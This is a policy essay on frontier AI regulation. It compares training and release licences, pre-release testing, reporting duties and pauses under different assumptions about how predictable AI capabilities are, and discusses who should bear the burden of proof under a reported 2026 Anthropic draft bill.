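| Licence to train | Partly | Mainly | Partly | Partly | Exempt runs that are very unlikely to cross a threshold |
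| Licence to release | No | Partly | Mainly | Mainly | Show which models need the fullest review |
| Testing before release | No | Partly | Mainly | Partly | Show which dangers to test for, and how hard |
| Reporting duty | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Show what to report, while increasing the value of the reports |
| Commitment tied to a capability threshold | Weakens it | Weakens it | Weakens it | Mainly | Make the trigger more dependable |

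Better prediction would weaken the case for pauses and caps more than the case for other precautionary rules. The 2023 open letter based its call for a pause partly on unpredictability, and a general cap on computation treats every large training run as a possible source of unknown danger. If forecasters could show that most runs would stay well below every threshold, stopping them all would be hard to defend.

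Forecasting could nevertheless strengthen the case for a short, specific pause. If a danger is 6 months away and the safeguards need 18, they will be a year late. A pause is the only rule in the table that lengthens the warning time instead of shortening the response time. Without a forecast, nobody could say how long the pause should last. Sunstein's objection would still apply, since a pause that binds only careful developers might let less careful ones overtake them.

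Anderljung and colleagues suggest the milder restriction of avoiding large jumps in capability between one generation of models and the next. The metric-artifact explanation gives this rule some support, even though the rule seems to depend on sharpness. In the earlier example of ten-token answers, the jump in exact match split into moderate steps when the laboratory trained all six models instead of three. Smaller steps would give evaluators more chances to notice progress, even if the metric and the gaps between models had produced the whole jump.

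A licence to train applies before there is a model to test, so the regulator has to rely on a prediction. If predictions are poor, the regulator must either require licences for many harmless runs or miss some dangerous ones. With a licence to release, the regulator can examine the finished model. The main reason to require one is that testing may have missed something and a mistake may be impossible to undo. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how quickly capabilities spread. DeepMind developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. A group of researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and release the result openly. They also point out that thieves can steal a model before its release, which a release licence would not prevent.

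**Commitments tied to thresholds.** Surprise makes the commitments in developers' safety policies less effective, even though people often justify them by saying that abilities arrive unexpectedly. If a model jumps from well below a threshold to well above it, the developer has no time to prepare the promised safeguards, and if nobody detects the capability, the commitment never takes effect. Someone who accepts the Stanford finding should therefore have more confidence in this kind of rule. An early legal requirement to make and keep such commitments could appeal to people who expect plenty of warning before danger arises.

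A forecast can make an overly burdensome rule worthwhile by narrowing the set of models it covers. Suppose 20 models exceed a compute threshold and 2 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that the rule imposes 1 unit of burden for each model it covers and prevents 5 units of harm from each dangerous one. Covering all 20 models imposes 20 units of burden to prevent 10 units of harm. If a forecast narrows the list to 4 models, including both dangerous ones, the burden falls to 4 units and the rule still prevents 10 units of harm.

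According to Caputo, predictable scaling helps governments prepare for the risks of the next models and direct rules at the few large companies building them. He fears that if progress comes from less predictable sources, rules will become either ineffective or overbearing. Anderljung and colleagues make the fullest early argument for regulation based on unexpected capabilities, but they also see a case for narrower rules when a danger is foreseeable. They leave AI systems built for one dangerous purpose, such as finding the most toxic chemicals, out of their definition of frontier models because the harm is foreseeable and a more targeted law may suit it better.

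A foreseeable danger may also attract wider political support. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill. Klobuchar argued for acting now, while Cruz said the bill addressed catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Neither relied on the idea that AI abilities appear suddenly.

### Rules that produce evidence

Reporting and testing are also justified because they supply the evidence that every other decision needs. This argument was central to a 2025 debate over "evidence-based AI policy".

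In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They noted that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed that regulation first aim to discover and study risks, and listed 15 regulatory goals that would help. If a government refuses to require any disclosure until it has proof, it may never get that proof, because the companies hold most of it.

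Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors put more weight on evidence as a guide to policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* that summer. They wanted policy to reflect scientific understanding instead of hype, but also to help produce evidence faster through testing before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

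Casper and his co-authors worry more that the demand for evidence will become an excuse for doing nothing, while Bommasani and his co-authors, writing in *Science*, worry more that rules will rest on weak claims. They largely agree on the cheapest early rules, though. Bommasani's co-authors included Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the Stanford paper on emergence, and Arvind Narayanan, who opposes drastic intervention. Evidently, someone can believe that abilities are more predictable than people thought and still want developers to test and disclose.

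The metric debate makes this agreement on reporting more important. The Stanford researchers could rescore GPT-3's arithmetic only because outsiders could query the model. If a developer publishes only a pass rate, outsiders can't look for a better surrogate measure. People who favor waiting and promise that warnings will come therefore have a particular reason to support mandatory reporting of detailed results. This requirement can be worthwhile even if forecasts become excellent, because governments get no warning from forecasts that companies keep private.

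Rules that produce evidence are not enough on their own, because a government could receive an accurate report that a model is dangerous and still lack the legal power to act on it.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic had argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Many safety advocates thought the bill made it too difficult to block such releases.

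*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the conditions. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case.

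According to Hashim, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft is nearly the reverse of the Wingspread Statement, because the government would bear the burden of proof and uncertainty about the danger would count in the developer's favour.

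The imminence requirement also limits when the department can use the power. A forecast that models will cross a threshold in a year may be excellent, but a court could reasonably find that a danger a year away is not imminent. Crossing dates are often uncertain by many months, so the department could seldom prove imminence from a trend and would usually need test results from a finished model. Anthropic's own June framework set a lower bar in its general definition of catastrophic risk, which referred to a foreseeable and *material* risk.

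The test results would come largely from independent evaluators. Stanciuc reports that evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, and that the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the draft is weakest on undetected capabilities, and better forecasting would only partly make up for that.

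In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the basic approach but accepted that the text needed work. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers. But he considered the power to halt a model substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, and said that courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the power could never be used. Mowshowitz replied that frontier AI could cause permanent losses of a kind that ordinary workplace hazards do not, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

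A short calculation helps to show what they disagree about. Let p be the probability that a model would cause the disaster, H the harm of wrongly allowing it, and B the harm of wrongly blocking it. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H is 20 times B, the government should block the model once p exceeds about 5%. A court that required disaster to be more likely than not would refuse to allow a block whenever p was between 5% and 50%. Persson (2016) counts cases like this, where avoiding a missed danger matters more than avoiding a false alarm, among those that call for extra precaution.

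Cimino's concern about abuse affects B. A government that could halt any model on slight evidence might use the threat against companies it disliked, and the harm would extend beyond one delayed product. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's own experience as a target of the executive branch. A large B is a good reason for quick court review but a weaker reason for making the department prove its case before even a temporary block, because a court can lift a mistaken block within days.

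The draft would also have made errors slow to correct. According to Hashim, it gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it overrode several state laws on frontier AI. Congress would have had to pass another law to strengthen the rules, which would again have taken as long as ordinary legislation. After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws and it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

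Who should bear the burden of proof may depend on how a model is released. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it after a mistake, although some harm may already have occurred. Nobody can withdraw copies that people have downloaded, so a government has good reason to require proof of safety before an open release of a highly capable model, however accurately people predicted its abilities.
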